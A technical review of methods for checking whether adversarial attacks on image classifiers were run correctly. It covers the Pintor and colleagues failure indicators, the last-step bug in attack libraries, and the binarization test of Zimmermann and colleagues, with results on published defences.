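In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) removed parts of AutoAttack and tested what remained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three sound models, Square Attack found almost no new adversarial examples, although it accounted for about half of all queries. On a fourth model, whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients, it raised the attack success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra attacks aren't worth the extra computation for standard robust models. That is reasonable for a model already known to have good gradients, but an evaluator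 usually doesn't know this in advance, and Square Attack's failure to find new adversarial examples is part of the evidence for it. Running Square Attack on a few hundred of the images that survive the other attacks would be a sensible compromise.

### Randomised models and shared failures

Randomness can defeat black-box attacks even when it gives no protection against gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues built an ensemble of three undefended networks and picked one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2%, but Square Attack reduced it only to 76%. Square Attack compares the model's outputs before and after each change to determine whether to keep it, and this comparison is mostly noise when different networks may have produced the two outputs.

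Gradient attacks may therefore beat black-box attacks by a wide margin just because the black-box attacks are broken too. Boytsov and colleagues demonstrated this problem by combining randomness with their front end, using classifiers that had undergone light adversarial training. AutoAttack's gradient attacks left the random ensemble with 92.4% accuracy, and adding Square Attack reduced that only to 90.8%. Transferring examples made for the classifiers without their front ends reduced it to 18.2%, which exposed a fault that was barely visible in the comparison with Square Attack.

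AutoAttack detects random outputs, but Boytsov and colleagues call its warning easy to miss. Users who follow the warning switch to a version for randomised models that contains only gradient attacks, so they lose the black-box comparison. Holding the random choice fixed helps. On a single network with the same front end and the same light adversarial training, Square Attack reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%, which clearly reversed the expected order of strength.

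Random sampling can overstate how often attacks on a randomised model succeed, because 100,000 queries give the model many chances to make a mistake through its own randomness. An evaluator has to query each apparent success again before counting it.

A comparison can expose a fault only if the attacks don't share it. PGD, AutoPGD and the momentum method all follow the gradient of a loss, so if that gradient is useless, they will all fail and may well still finish in the expected order. *AttackBench* has the same limitation. To avoid having to know the order beforehand, Cinà and colleagues combine the best results of all the attacks they tested and score each attack by how close it comes to the combination. An attack that falls far short is certainly missing adversarial examples. But if every attack misses the same ones, the combination misses them too, and a poor attack can get a good score.

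## Warning signs in the attack's own optimisation record

The record of a single attack can sometimes expose a fault that comparing attacks would miss because they all share it. At every step, PGD produces an image, a loss and a gradient, and the model labels the image. Evaluations usually keep only the final image. The rest of the record often shows whether the search was working, and checking it takes little extra computation.

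### Loss curves and extra iterations

The easiest check is to plot the loss for one image against the number of steps. The PGD formula given earlier raises the model's loss, but both Carlini and colleagues and Pintor and colleagues reverse the sign, so a working attack lowers its loss. The curves and formulas below follow that convention. The loss should fall on most steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a smaller step size if it jumps up and down. If the loss is flat from the start, the gradient is probably zero. If it is still falling at the end, the attack stopped too early.

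A second plot shows the share of images on which the attack has succeeded by each step. Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing it for at least a few inputs and adding steps until the curve levels off. They say that white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1 (presumably one brightness level out of 255). They see little reason to stop at 100, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

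An evaluator can draw the success curve from one run by noting the first step at which the model mislabels each image. One run is also enough for the doubling test if PGD uses a fixed step size and the model is deterministic, because the first 100 steps of a 200-step run are then identical to a 100-step run from the same starting point. AutoPGD needs two separate runs for the test, because its step sizes depend on the planned length of the attack.

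*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three "superficial" causes of failed attacks, one of which is too few iterations. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one CIFAR-10 network without regularisation and another with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they strengthened as training went on. With five PGD steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the second network kept 7.11% accuracy and the first only 0.12%. With 100 steps, the second fell below 0.1% too. Anyone comparing the networks at only five steps would have wrongly concluded that weight decay improved robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan also made PGD stronger for the same amount of computation by starting it in a direction where the loss curves sharply. Estimating this direction takes two extra gradient computations.

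A flat success curve doesn't prove that an attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues mention a case in which an attack needed a million iterations, and doubling from 100 to 200 iterations would probably not have revealed that. An attack with a zero gradient gets the same result after any number of iterations, so it always passes the doubling test.

PGD can also get stuck in a cycle. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that when PGD can't find an adversarial example, it often returns to a perturbation it has already tried. If the model is deterministic and the step size is fixed, the attack then repeats that cycle forever, so stopping it saves computation without changing the result. But a cycle doesn't show that the image is robust. In the earlier one-pixel example where FGSM beat PGD, PGD moved back and forth across a peak in the loss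 while an adversarial example lay further away. A zero gradient produces the shortest possible cycle, because the attack never leaves its starting point. Before counting a cycling image as robust, an evaluator should check for zero gradients and try other random starts.

### Missing and unstable gradients

Pintor and colleagues turned signs like these into indicators that software can compute. They calculate the two gradient indicators on ten images before running the full attack, and report a problem if any of the ten images triggers an alarm.

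I1, "unavailable gradients", equals 1 for an image if the loss gradient is exactly zero or computing it produces an error. The usual fix is BPDA, which in its simplest form computes gradients as if the faulty component left its input unchanged. If the cause is a saturated loss, the attack can use the logits instead of the probabilities.

I1 misses gradients that are useless but not exactly zero. A nearly saturated loss can produce such gradients, because rounding errors corrupt the tiny values. Lee and Chandrakasan found many failed attacks where the loss was below 10⁻⁸, in ordinary networks with no defence. Their best remedy was to aim the attack at the model's second most likely class, for which the loss is larger. With perturbations of up to 4/255, this reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. On a TinyImageNet network, accuracy under the single-step FGSM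 attack fell from 19.78% to 3.36%.

The remaining superficial cause comes from ReLU and max pooling, two standard parts of image networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window. Gradients flow only through the units that are active at the current image, but an attack step can change which units are active. In one network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both operations with smooth approximations when computing gradients. This lowered one network's accuracy under FGSM by ten points, but changed accuracy under PGD by less than half a point on all eight networks they tested. PGD takes smaller steps, so fewer units switch at each step. I1 can't detect this fault either, because the gradient exists and isn't zero.

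Saturation is still a problem. After training, the classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* often assigned all their confidence to one of two classes, and SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 then had zero gradients. On VGG-16, AutoPGD's results did not change monotonically as the budget grew. The researchers fixed the attack with a modified DLR loss, since the original needs a third-largest logit and these models have only two classes.

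I2, "unstable predictions", covers gradients that exist but are useless because the loss fluctuates wildly around the image. It compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L_s at s random neighbours:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Pintor and colleagues draw 100 neighbours from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.001, and I2 fires if V is at least 10%. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the image, 1.7 at half of the neighbours and 2.3 at the other half. Each neighbour's loss differs from the image's by 15%, so V is 15% and I2 fires. A change of length 0.001, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only about 0.005 of one brightness level, so a smooth model's loss should hardly change.

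Anyone reimplementing I2 has to choose between sampling from a ball of radius 0.001 and sampling from a cube with sides of 0.001, as the pseudocode in Pintor and colleagues does. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point in the cube is about 0.016 from the image, 16 times the radius of the ball, so the cube version will tend to give higher values of V.

The fix is to average over random draws, as the earlier attacks on randomised defences did. This is called expectation over transformation (EoT). If the model isn't random, the draws can be small random changes to the image.

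### Incomplete optimisation

I4, "incomplete optimisation", automates the question of whether the loss was still falling when the attack ended. Individual losses can be noisy, so it uses the lowest loss reached so far. Write L̂⁽ⁱ⁾ for the lowest loss up to step i of an n-step attack. The indicator measures how much of the total decrease came in the last k steps:

$$D(x) = \frac{\hat{L}^{(n-k)} - \hat{L}^{(n)}}{\hat{L}^{(0)} - \hat{L}^{(n)}}$$

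Pintor and colleagues set k to 10 and treat I4 as triggered if D is at least 1%. If the best loss starts at 10, is 2.3 ten steps before the end and finishes at 2.0, it has fallen by 0.3 in the last ten steps out of a total of 8. D is then 3.75%, which triggers I4. The remedy is to use more steps or larger ones.

Here too the pseudocode differs from the definition, because it divides by the full range of the raw losses. If the loss in this example had briefly jumped to 50, the result would have been 0.3/48, or about 0.6%, which would not have raised an alarm even though the attack was still improving.

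The ten-step window makes I4 unreliable for both short and long attacks. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% unless the loss never improved. I4 then fires automatically, which shows only that the attack was short. An attack that improves steadily over 2,000 steps makes only 0.5% of its progress in the last ten, so I4 doesn't fire even though the attack has clearly not converged. The doubling test is better for long runs, and a window that grows with the length of the attack would probably work better than a fixed one.

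### Silent success and the last-step bug

An attack can find an adversarial example but finish on an image that the model classifies correctly. I3, "silent success", equals 1 when this happens. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in four widely used Python libraries (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6) returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. AutoAttack had a related fault. When it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image, which can distort an evaluation that transfers the results to another model.

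The bug rarely matters on a smooth model, where an attack that has crossed into a wrong class usually moves further into it, but it matters much more when the loss is noisy. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image can alter the output abruptly. The original attack left 67 of 100 images correctly classified, but the model had misclassified 23 of those at an earlier step. Counting those 23 as successes would have reduced robust accuracy to 44% without improving the search.

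Not every library has fixed this. As of July 2026, the online source code of torchattacks still ran PGD for a set number of steps and returned the last image. With the default of ten steps, I4 would nearly always fire too. Foolbox may not have changed either. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a secml-torch tutorial from the laboratory behind the indicators, attacks five images on a k-winners-take-all model. Foolbox's PGD failed on all five. The laboratory's own PGD, which used the same settings but kept the best step, succeeded on two, and averaging gradient estimates from 300 nearby points raised that to four. Five images are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the two implementations may differ in other ways.

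MIT Lincoln Laboratory's rai_toolbox makes the behaviour a setting and keeps the best step by default.

An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss can still discard an adversarial example. Suppose that at one step the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. It classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. At another step, it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, so it misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.80. The attack keeps the first image because its loss is higher. The code should look for misclassified images first and use the loss only to choose among them. Evaluators can also record the predicted label at each step themselves, using any library that exposes the intermediate images.

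### Transfer failure

Some defences include a separate detector or a component that an attack can't differentiate through. Evaluators often attack a simplified model without that part and then test the resulting images on the full defence. The indicator I5, "transfer failure", equals 1 if an attack succeeds on the simplified model but fails on the full one.

Pintor and colleagues give the example of a defence that applies JPEG compression to each image before classifying it. Its designers could not compute gradients through the compression, so they used DeepFool to attack the network without it. DeepFool searches for the smallest successful change, so its images lie only just inside the wrong class, and compression can easily push them back. The fix was to approximate the gradient through the compression and use PGD to make the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer.

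I5 would also fire on a defence that worked, because images that fool a simplified model should then fail against the full one. It shows only that nobody has properly attacked the full defence, which may still be strong. I5 also does not fire when the attack is too weak to fool even the simplified model.

### Seven defences and two controls

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven published defences and two controls, with 100 images for each. They selected most of the defences because earlier work had shown their evaluations to be wrong. An exception was Deep Neural Rejection, the defence with a reject class, whose evaluation nobody had previously found faulty. The table shows which of I1 to I5 fired on each original evaluation. Percentages in brackets are shares of the 100 images, except for I2, which they computed on ten. The last column gives the better result from AutoPGD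 with its two loss functions.

| Model | Alarms | Original robust accuracy | After fixes | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | I1 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | I2 (10 of 10), I3 (23%), I4 (11%) | 67% | 9% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | I2 (10 of 10), I3 (33%), I4 (90%) | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| Ensemble diversity | I4 (100%) | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | I4 (74%), I5 (6%) | 77% | 1% | 3% |
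| JPEG compression, direct attack | I1 | 85% | 1% | not possible |
| JPEG compression, transferred attack | I5 (78%) | 74% | 1% | 51% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | I4 (100%) | 75% | 3% | 2% |
| Control: undefended network | none | 0% | not needed | not run |
| Control: adversarially trained network | none | 48% | not needed | not run |

Every flawed evaluation triggered at least one indicator, and neither control triggered any. In each flawed evaluation, repairing the attack reduced the model's accuracy to below 10%.

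The repairs varied a lot in difficulty. Training with defensive distillation saturates a network's final layer, so working from the logits was enough. The ten-step attack on ensemble diversity needed only more steps. For k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, kept the best step and ran the attack for longer. I4 still fired on 6% of images afterwards, so even 9% may be too high. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" detects attacks by measuring how much the model's decision changes near an input. Its repair included restoring the missing sign function. Pintor and colleagues combined the JPEG defence with a gradient-distorting layer originally designed to prevent model theft, so the defence they tested was not quite the published one.

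The 95% robust accuracy reported for defensive distillation may have been impossible. The paper's main text gives the budget for MNIST models as 0.5, but the appendix gives 0.3. If 0.5 is correct, the grey-image argument limits robust accuracy to roughly 10% on these ten classes, so a reader could have rejected the result without using any indicator.

AutoPGD also exposed an overestimate in all seven defences, and for four of them its better result was within two points of the repaired attack's. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a robustness figure is too high could start by running AutoPGD with both losses. The indicators are more useful for finding the cause. AutoPGD left k-winners-take-all with 28% accuracy, which might have looked like the result of a thorough evaluation, but I2 fired on all ten images, which pointed to averaging as the next thing to try.

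### How much the thresholds and the alarms can support

Pintor and colleagues chose the thresholds for I2 and I4 using the same nine models they report results on. The threshold for I2 looks safe. The average V was 41% for k-winners-take-all and 100% for random transformations, but about 3% or less for every other model, so any threshold from 10% to 30% would have produced the same results.

The margin for I4 is much smaller. For the undefended control, D averaged 0.28% over ten images, with a standard deviation of 0.78%. Ten values between 0 and 1% with that average can't have a standard deviation that large, so at least one image exceeded the 1% threshold, even though the main results list no alarm for this model. With only two controls, the experiment provides very little information about how often the indicators give false alarms on sound evaluations.

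A more recent score, from *Auto-ART*, has a bigger problem because, as defined, it misses the most familiar kind of gradient masking. It averages the ℓ2 length of the loss gradient over a set of inputs and treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking, so a model whose gradients are all zero gets the lowest possible score and isn't flagged. The paper combines the score with two other signals, a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results and a gradient sensitivity to noise above 0.1, and reports masking if at least two of the three are present. A model with zero gradients everywhere would probably show only the gap, since noise doesn't change a gradient that is always zero, and the combined rule would then miss it too. *Auto-ART* set the score's threshold to detect at least 92% of twelve configurations known to mask gradients, but that figure doesn't measure how often the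 score flags models that don't mask them.

Loss curves are also a poor guide to how robust a model is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded complete 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a clothing-image dataset, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model. Adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients were similarly consistent from one step to the next. The models differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first misclassification. This was a small study of one simple architecture, but it supports using the loss curve to debug an attack rather than to compare defences.

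All of these checks require access to the attack's run, so a reader who has only the published paper can't apply them. The indicators are also meant for gradient-based attacks. In a random search such as Square Attack, long stretches without improvement in the loss are normal, so the threshold for I4 would not apply.

An attack can also fail badly without triggering any of I1 to I5. AutoPGD with the DLR loss reduced the accuracy of the defence in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" only to 68%, while the repaired attack reduced it to 1%. Only I6, the unbounded test, detected the failure. I1 to I5 also missed the failure on the confidence-calibrated model of Stutz and colleagues, whose 90% robust accuracy was greatly inflated. In both cases the gradients were available and stable and the loss had levelled off, but the attack optimised the wrong objective for a model that could reject inputs.

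## The active test: planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the attack finds it

Passive tests look for known signs of a faulty attack, so they may miss an unfamiliar fault. An evaluator can instead run the attack on a model known to have an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack doesn't find one, the attack is at fault.

### Attacking undefended and deliberately broken models

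In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend simple versions of this test for some evaluations. They warn that it is "unfortunately easy to design an attack that will never be effective" against any model, so they advise anyone who writes a new attack for a particular defence to try it on defences that others have already broken, or on a model made insecure on purpose.

They also suggest removing the protective parts of a defence and attacking what is left. Defences often include changes that have nothing to do with security, such as extra layers that restore lost accuracy. Suppose a designer adds a denoising network for protection and rounds the pixel values so that the network runs faster. Without the denoiser the model has no protection, but the rounding still gives PGD a gradient of zero. If the stripped model keeps 80% accuracy under attack, the designer knows that the attack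 doesn't work through rounding. If the defence's strength is adjustable, the designer can also turn it down and check that the model becomes vulnerable.

These checks are weak because the model under attack may differ too much from the defended one. PGD's success against nearly every undefended network is no evidence that it can break thermometer encoding, where the true gradients are zero almost everywhere. The ideal test model would keep whatever makes the defence hard to attack but would certainly have an adversarial example.

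Zimmermann and colleagues built such a model in 2022 and called their procedure the binarization test. They reused an idea from a failed defence by Shan and colleagues, which had planted weaknesses in a network as "honeypots" to lure attackers into changes that a detector could recognise. Zimmermann and colleagues planted theirs to test attacks instead.

### Building the modified model

A standard image classifier consists of a feature extractor and a linear readout. The feature extractor, written f\*, is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The readout is the last layer, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features. The binarization test keeps the extractor and replaces the readout with a new one that has only two classes.

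The new readout is different for every test image. For an image x_c and a budget ε, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed region around x_c, and add x_c itself. These are the inner points.
2. Draw one or more random points at distance exactly ε from x_c. These are the edge points.
3. Pass all of them through the feature extractor.
4. Train a linear readout g to label the inner points 0 and the edge points 1, and check that it gets every one of them right.
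5. Rescale g so that its logits cover about the same range as the original model's.
6. Run the original attack, with its original budget and settings, on the combined model h(x) = g(f\*(x)), starting from x_c.

The attack succeeds if it finds an image within the budget that h labels 1. The test score is the share of test images on which it succeeds.

With d for the distance in the chosen norm, the inner points satisfy

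$$d(x_c, \hat{x}) < \xi\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 < \xi < 1,$$

so a gap separates them from the edge. Zimmermann and colleagues used a gap of 5% of the budget. At a budget of 8/255, this means that no pixel value of an inner point differs from the original by more than 7.6/255.

A small example shows what the readout does. Suppose the extractor produces two features. The clean image has features (1.0, 0.2), two other inner points have (1.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.4), and the edge point has (1.1, 0.9). The readout

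$$g(z) = z_2 - 0.65$$

is negative for all three inner points and positive for the edge point, so it separates them perfectly. The attack starts at −0.45 and has to find a change to the image that makes the score positive.

### Why an adversarial example must exist

Perfect separation guarantees that the clean image has an adversarial example. The clean image is an inner point, so h labels it 0. Each edge point is labeled 1, and the attacker may use it because it is at distance ε from the clean image.

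The unbounded test enlarges the perturbation budget to guarantee that an adversarial example exists. The binarization test provides this guarantee by changing the model instead, so a successful attack has to work within the original budget.

The guarantee requires edge points to be valid images, because an attack that clips pixel values to their normal range can't reach invalid ones. If the random draw lowers a pixel that is already black, the evaluator has to clip the result before extracting its features. The model also has to be deterministic. If its features change from one run to the next, a readout that separated the points during training may not separate them during the attack.

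Perfect separation is usually easy to achieve. A linear readout can separate a single edge point from the inner points unless the edge point's features are a weighted average of the inner points' features, which is unlikely when the extractor produces hundreds of features. Zimmermann and colleagues skip any image for which training fails. This happened for only a few images, all with a defence called mixup inference, and they attribute it to that defence's randomness.

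An evaluator should still report how many images the test skipped. If a defence rounds pixel values so coarsely that every allowed change to an image gives exactly the same features, no readout can separate the points, and the model is robust on that image. The test can't be used there, so the attack hasn't failed the test.

Extremely large logits can make the loss gradient exactly zero, which can cause an attack to fail. Rescaling the logits in step 5 preserves this problem if the original model has it. Without rescaling, the new readout could produce small logits, and a broken attack could pass the test. In the two-feature example, multiplying the readout by 100 changes the scores of the clean image and the edge point from −0.45 and 0.25 to −45 and 25. The labels stay the same, so the guarantee still holds.

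### Setting the difficulty

A guaranteed adversarial example may be so easy to find that any attack passes, or so hard to find that even a good attack fails. The evaluator can adjust the difficulty in several ways. Adding inner points makes the test harder because the readout has to assign label 0 to a larger sample of the region, while adding edge points makes it easier because each one is another adversarial example.

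The position of the decision boundary also matters. Many readouts separate the same points perfectly, and the test is hardest when the boundary lies just short of the edge point. If s_in is the highest score of any inner point and s_edge is the score of the edge point, the threshold for label 1 is

$$t = s_{in} + \kappa\,(s_{edge} - s_{in}), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

In the two-feature example, the scores are 0.4 and 0.9. With κ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.65, as before. With κ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, the threshold is 0.8995, and the edge point's score of 0.9 only just exceeds it. Zimmermann and colleagues define κ in words as the relative distance from the edge point to the boundary, which would make the test easy when κ is large. But they also write that a larger κ puts the boundary closer to the edge point, and the formula here follows that statement.

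To measure difficulty, the evaluator also runs a random attack on h, using the sampling described earlier. The number of draws should roughly match the number of queries the real attack makes. The experiments used 400 draws per image, half from the interior of the ℓ∞ region and half from its corners, where every pixel value has changed by exactly ε. Including corners raised the random attack's success rate significantly.

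A linear model like the one used earlier for random sampling illustrates a well-designed test. Suppose the features are just the pixel values, the edge point is a random corner, and the readout weights every pixel equally in the direction of that corner. Relative to the clean image, the edge point scores 3,072ε, while another random corner's score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 55ε. Reaching even half the edge point's score by random sampling would therefore take a draw nearly 28 standard deviations above the mean. A single gradient step that uses the whole budget lands exactly on the edge point.

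Real feature extractors can behave differently. A random corner is about 55ε from the clean image in ℓ2 distance, while a typical inner point, drawn uniformly with a 5% gap, is only about 30ε away. If the features reflect the amount of noise in an image, the readout may learn to tell strong noise from weak noise. Almost any corner would then count as an adversarial example, and an attack could pass the test without useful gradients.

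Zimmermann and colleagues show the effect of difficulty on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which trains a network to keep the features of different classes apart. The original PGD attack left this defence with 32.32% accuracy, AutoPGD left 8.16%, and FAB, the component of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful change, left 0.71%. As κ increased, the test scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell, as did the random attack's success rate, while FAB kept a perfect score. The attack that did best on the modified model also did best on the real defence, which is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one defence and three attacks.

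They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack gets a nearly perfect score. If the attack doesn't reach that score at any setting, it fails the test. If it does, the evaluator compares it with the random attack at that setting. A small gap means the attack is poor.

A designer who wants a defence to look good could keep making the test easier until a mediocre attack passes, because an easier test helps weak attacks too and the recommendation doesn't specify how large the gap has to be. It seems safer to set the difficulty using only the random attack, before running the attack under test. Zimmermann and colleagues did something close to this in their experiments, adjusting the difficulty until the random attack no longer succeeded too often.

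An attack passes if it scores at least 0.95, which means it can miss at most 25 of 512 test images. The standard error at that score is about one percentage point, so a score of 0.94 is not meaningfully different from one of 0.96. The threshold is a convention and doesn't follow from the guarantee, under which a perfect attack should score 1.

### Regular and inverted tests for detectors

Zimmermann and colleagues adapt the test to defences with a detector. In the regular test, they leave the detector unchanged and draw edge points until it accepts one. That point is then an adversarial example for the whole system.

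Some attacks try to imitate the features of an accepted input from another class, so they need an example of one. In the regular test, the evaluator also supplies these examples by drawing accepted points from outside the allowed region (at 1.75 times the budget in the experiments) and training the readout to label them 1.

An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the regular test, because the designers tuned the detector for the original classification task and it may rarely reject anything on the new two-class task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the detector rejects the planted edge point. The attack must then find an image that the readout labels 1 and the detector rejects. To run this test, the evaluator reverses the detector's output and repeats the regular procedure.

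An attack has to pass both tests, and a short calculation shows why one that ignores the detector can't. Suppose the detector rejects a share r of the images that the attack produces. Its score is at most 1 − r on the regular test and at most r on the inverted test, so

$$\min(\text{regular},\ \text{inverted}) \le \min(1-r,\ r) \le 0.5.$$

The calculation assumes that r is the same in both tests. This is only approximately true, because each test trains its own readout, but 0.5 is far below the pass mark.

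The published pseudocode for these tests appears to contain a mistake. It defines the detector's output as 1 for a rejected input, then keeps edge points with an output of 1 in the regular test. An implementation that followed it literally would plant a rejected point where the regular test needs an accepted one.

### Thirteen published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on thirteen published defences, using 512 random CIFAR-10 test images for each. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defences. For each defence, they tested the attack from the original evaluation and a later attack that had lowered the defence's robust accuracy by at least 12%. They ran the original attack with the designers' own code, changing as little as possible. The perturbation budget was 8/255 under ℓ∞, except for the honeypot defence, where it was 0.01.

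Eight defences have an ordinary linear readout. The test needed small adaptations for two others. Verma and Swami's defence combines several readouts, so the test trains several two-class readouts. A defence by Pang and colleagues compares an image's features with a fixed prototype for each class, so the test uses two of these prototypes as its classes. The remaining three defences have detectors.

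The table gives the results Zimmermann and colleagues reported for each defence.

| Defence | Designers | Original attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Buckman and colleagues | fail | pass |
| k-winners-take-all | Xiao and colleagues | fail | pass |
| Feature scattering | Zhang and Wang | pass | pass |
| Restricted hidden space | Mustafa and colleagues | fail | fail |
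| Mixup inference | Pang and colleagues | fail | fail |
| Mixed-precision ensemble | Sen and colleagues | pass | pass |
| Teacher-guided training | Sarkar and colleagues | fail | pass |
| Adversarial interpolation | Zhang and Xu | fail | fail |
| Error-correcting output codes | Verma and Swami | fail | pass |
| Class prototypes | Pang and colleagues | fail | pass |
| Statistical test on confidence (detector) | Roth and colleagues | fail | pass |
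| Honeypots (detector) | Shan and colleagues | fail | fail |
| ML-LOO (detector) | Yang, Chen and colleagues | fail | pass |

Eleven of the thirteen original attacks failed the test, which is a good detection rate. But every original evaluation in the experiment was flawed, so the experiment can't show how often the test would fail a sound one. Conventional adversarial training, where PGD is known to work well, would have been a useful control. The nine later attacks that passed provide some reassurance, since they show that good attacks can pass at the chosen difficulty.

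Most tests used 999 random inner points, one edge point at a corner and κ = 0.999. Feature scattering needed 9,999 inner points, and adversarial interpolation had ten edge points. The test therefore usually had to compute features for 1,001 points per image, including the clean image, before the attack could start. For 512 images, that is about the same as passing the whole CIFAR-10 training set through the network ten times. The experiments took around 2,500 GPU hours in total, or about 190 per defence on average, on graphics cards that were already a few years old.

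### Two defences that nobody had broken

The most persuasive results concern the defences by Sarkar and colleagues and by Yang, Chen and colleagues, because nobody had yet shown that their evaluations were wrong.

Sarkar and colleagues reported 60.15% robust accuracy for a training method in which a second network guides the first. Their attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, so it missed the planted adversarial example for about 96% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues then inspected the code and found an error in how it handled batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each activation a:

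$$\mathrm{BN}(a) = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

Here γ and β are learned numbers and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean μ and variance σ² come from the current batch of images. For evaluation they should be frozen at values stored during training. The evaluation code had left them unfrozen, so the model's behaviour changed while the attack was running. When this happens, a change to the image that helps the attack at one step may not help at the next.

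Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack got a perfect score on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to at most 1%. They report only the combined effect of the two repairs, so it isn't clear how much the extra steps contributed.

ML-LOO is a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how individual features contribute to a network's output. Its original evaluation reported 99% robust accuracy, but used an attack that targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test. The scores sum to 0.89, which is consistent with the limit of 1 derived above for an attack that ignores the detector.

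The replacement attack used PGD both to raise the classifier's loss and to move the image's features towards those of an ordinary image that the detector accepts. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

In both cases the test failure came before the successful attack, as an evaluator would want. But the score didn't identify the fault. Zimmermann and colleagues still had to read Sarkar and colleagues' code to find the normalisation error, and design a new attack for ML-LOO.

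### The two flaws that the test missed

The attack on Sen and colleagues' ensemble got a perfect score even though the evaluation was badly wrong. The attack worked, but the evaluation code gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one. This makes no difference for an image that the model classifies correctly. But if the model misclassifies a picture of a cat as "dog", the attack moves the image away from "dog" and may change the prediction to "cat", which the evaluation then counts as robust. Robust accuracy fell drastically once Zimmermann and colleagues supplied the true labels.

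The binarization test can't reveal this error because the modified model always classifies the clean image correctly, so the predicted label and the true label are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare their procedure to a unit test, which checks one component in isolation and can't detect that another part of the program calls it with the wrong input. Evaluators can avoid this bug by counting every image that the model misclassifies before the attack as an error, whatever the attack does to it.

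The other miss had a different cause. On Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering defence, the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not reduce that figure. If every image were equally easy to attack, a 75% success rate over 400 draws would mean that about one random point in 290 was adversarial. Passing such an easy test is not evidence of a good attack, so under Zimmermann and colleagues' own rule for comparing an attack with random search, this result is better described as inconclusive than as a pass.

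They suspect that many more inner points would have made the test hard enough. That may be right, but extra inner points would not help much if the readout had learned to recognise strong noise, since all inner points contain weaker noise than the corners. In that case, adding random corners to the points that the readout must label 0 would probably work better. The chosen edge point would remain adversarial, but most other corners would not.

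### Successful attacks that failed the test

Four of the later attacks broke their defences but scored below 0.95, though each scored higher than the original attack. Zimmermann and colleagues interpret these failures to reach 0.95 as signs that even better attacks exist.

The evidence for this is good in one case, the defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The later attack on it came from AutoAttack and was presumably AutoPGD, since FAB had a perfect score. AutoPGD reduced the defence's accuracy to 8.16%, but FAB reduced it to 0.71%, so the test had correctly identified an attack that was missing some adversarial examples. For mixup inference, the researchers who broke the defence had written that their attack could be improved. The attack on adversarial interpolation was another standard component of AutoAttack that nobody had adapted to the defence. For the honeypot defence, the low score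 is the only hint that a stronger attack exists.

Some of these failures could also have occurred because the test was too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that finding the planted example can be harder than finding an adversarial example in the real defence, so a strong attack may fail if the test's settings make it too difficult. Without a stronger attack to compare against, nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

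Either way, the defences are still broken, because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whichever attack is used. A low test score means only that the true figure may be even lower than the measured one. The test is most useful when an attack leaves accuracy high, because the robustness claim depends on the attack's failures only in that case.

### Limits of the test

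The test requires a model whose readout can be replaced without changing what makes the model hard to attack. Zimmermann and colleagues expect that an evaluator could adapt the test to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by comparing its features with stored examples. The test may be impossible for classifiers that use a generative model to estimate how likely the image is under each class, because they have no separate final layer to retrain.

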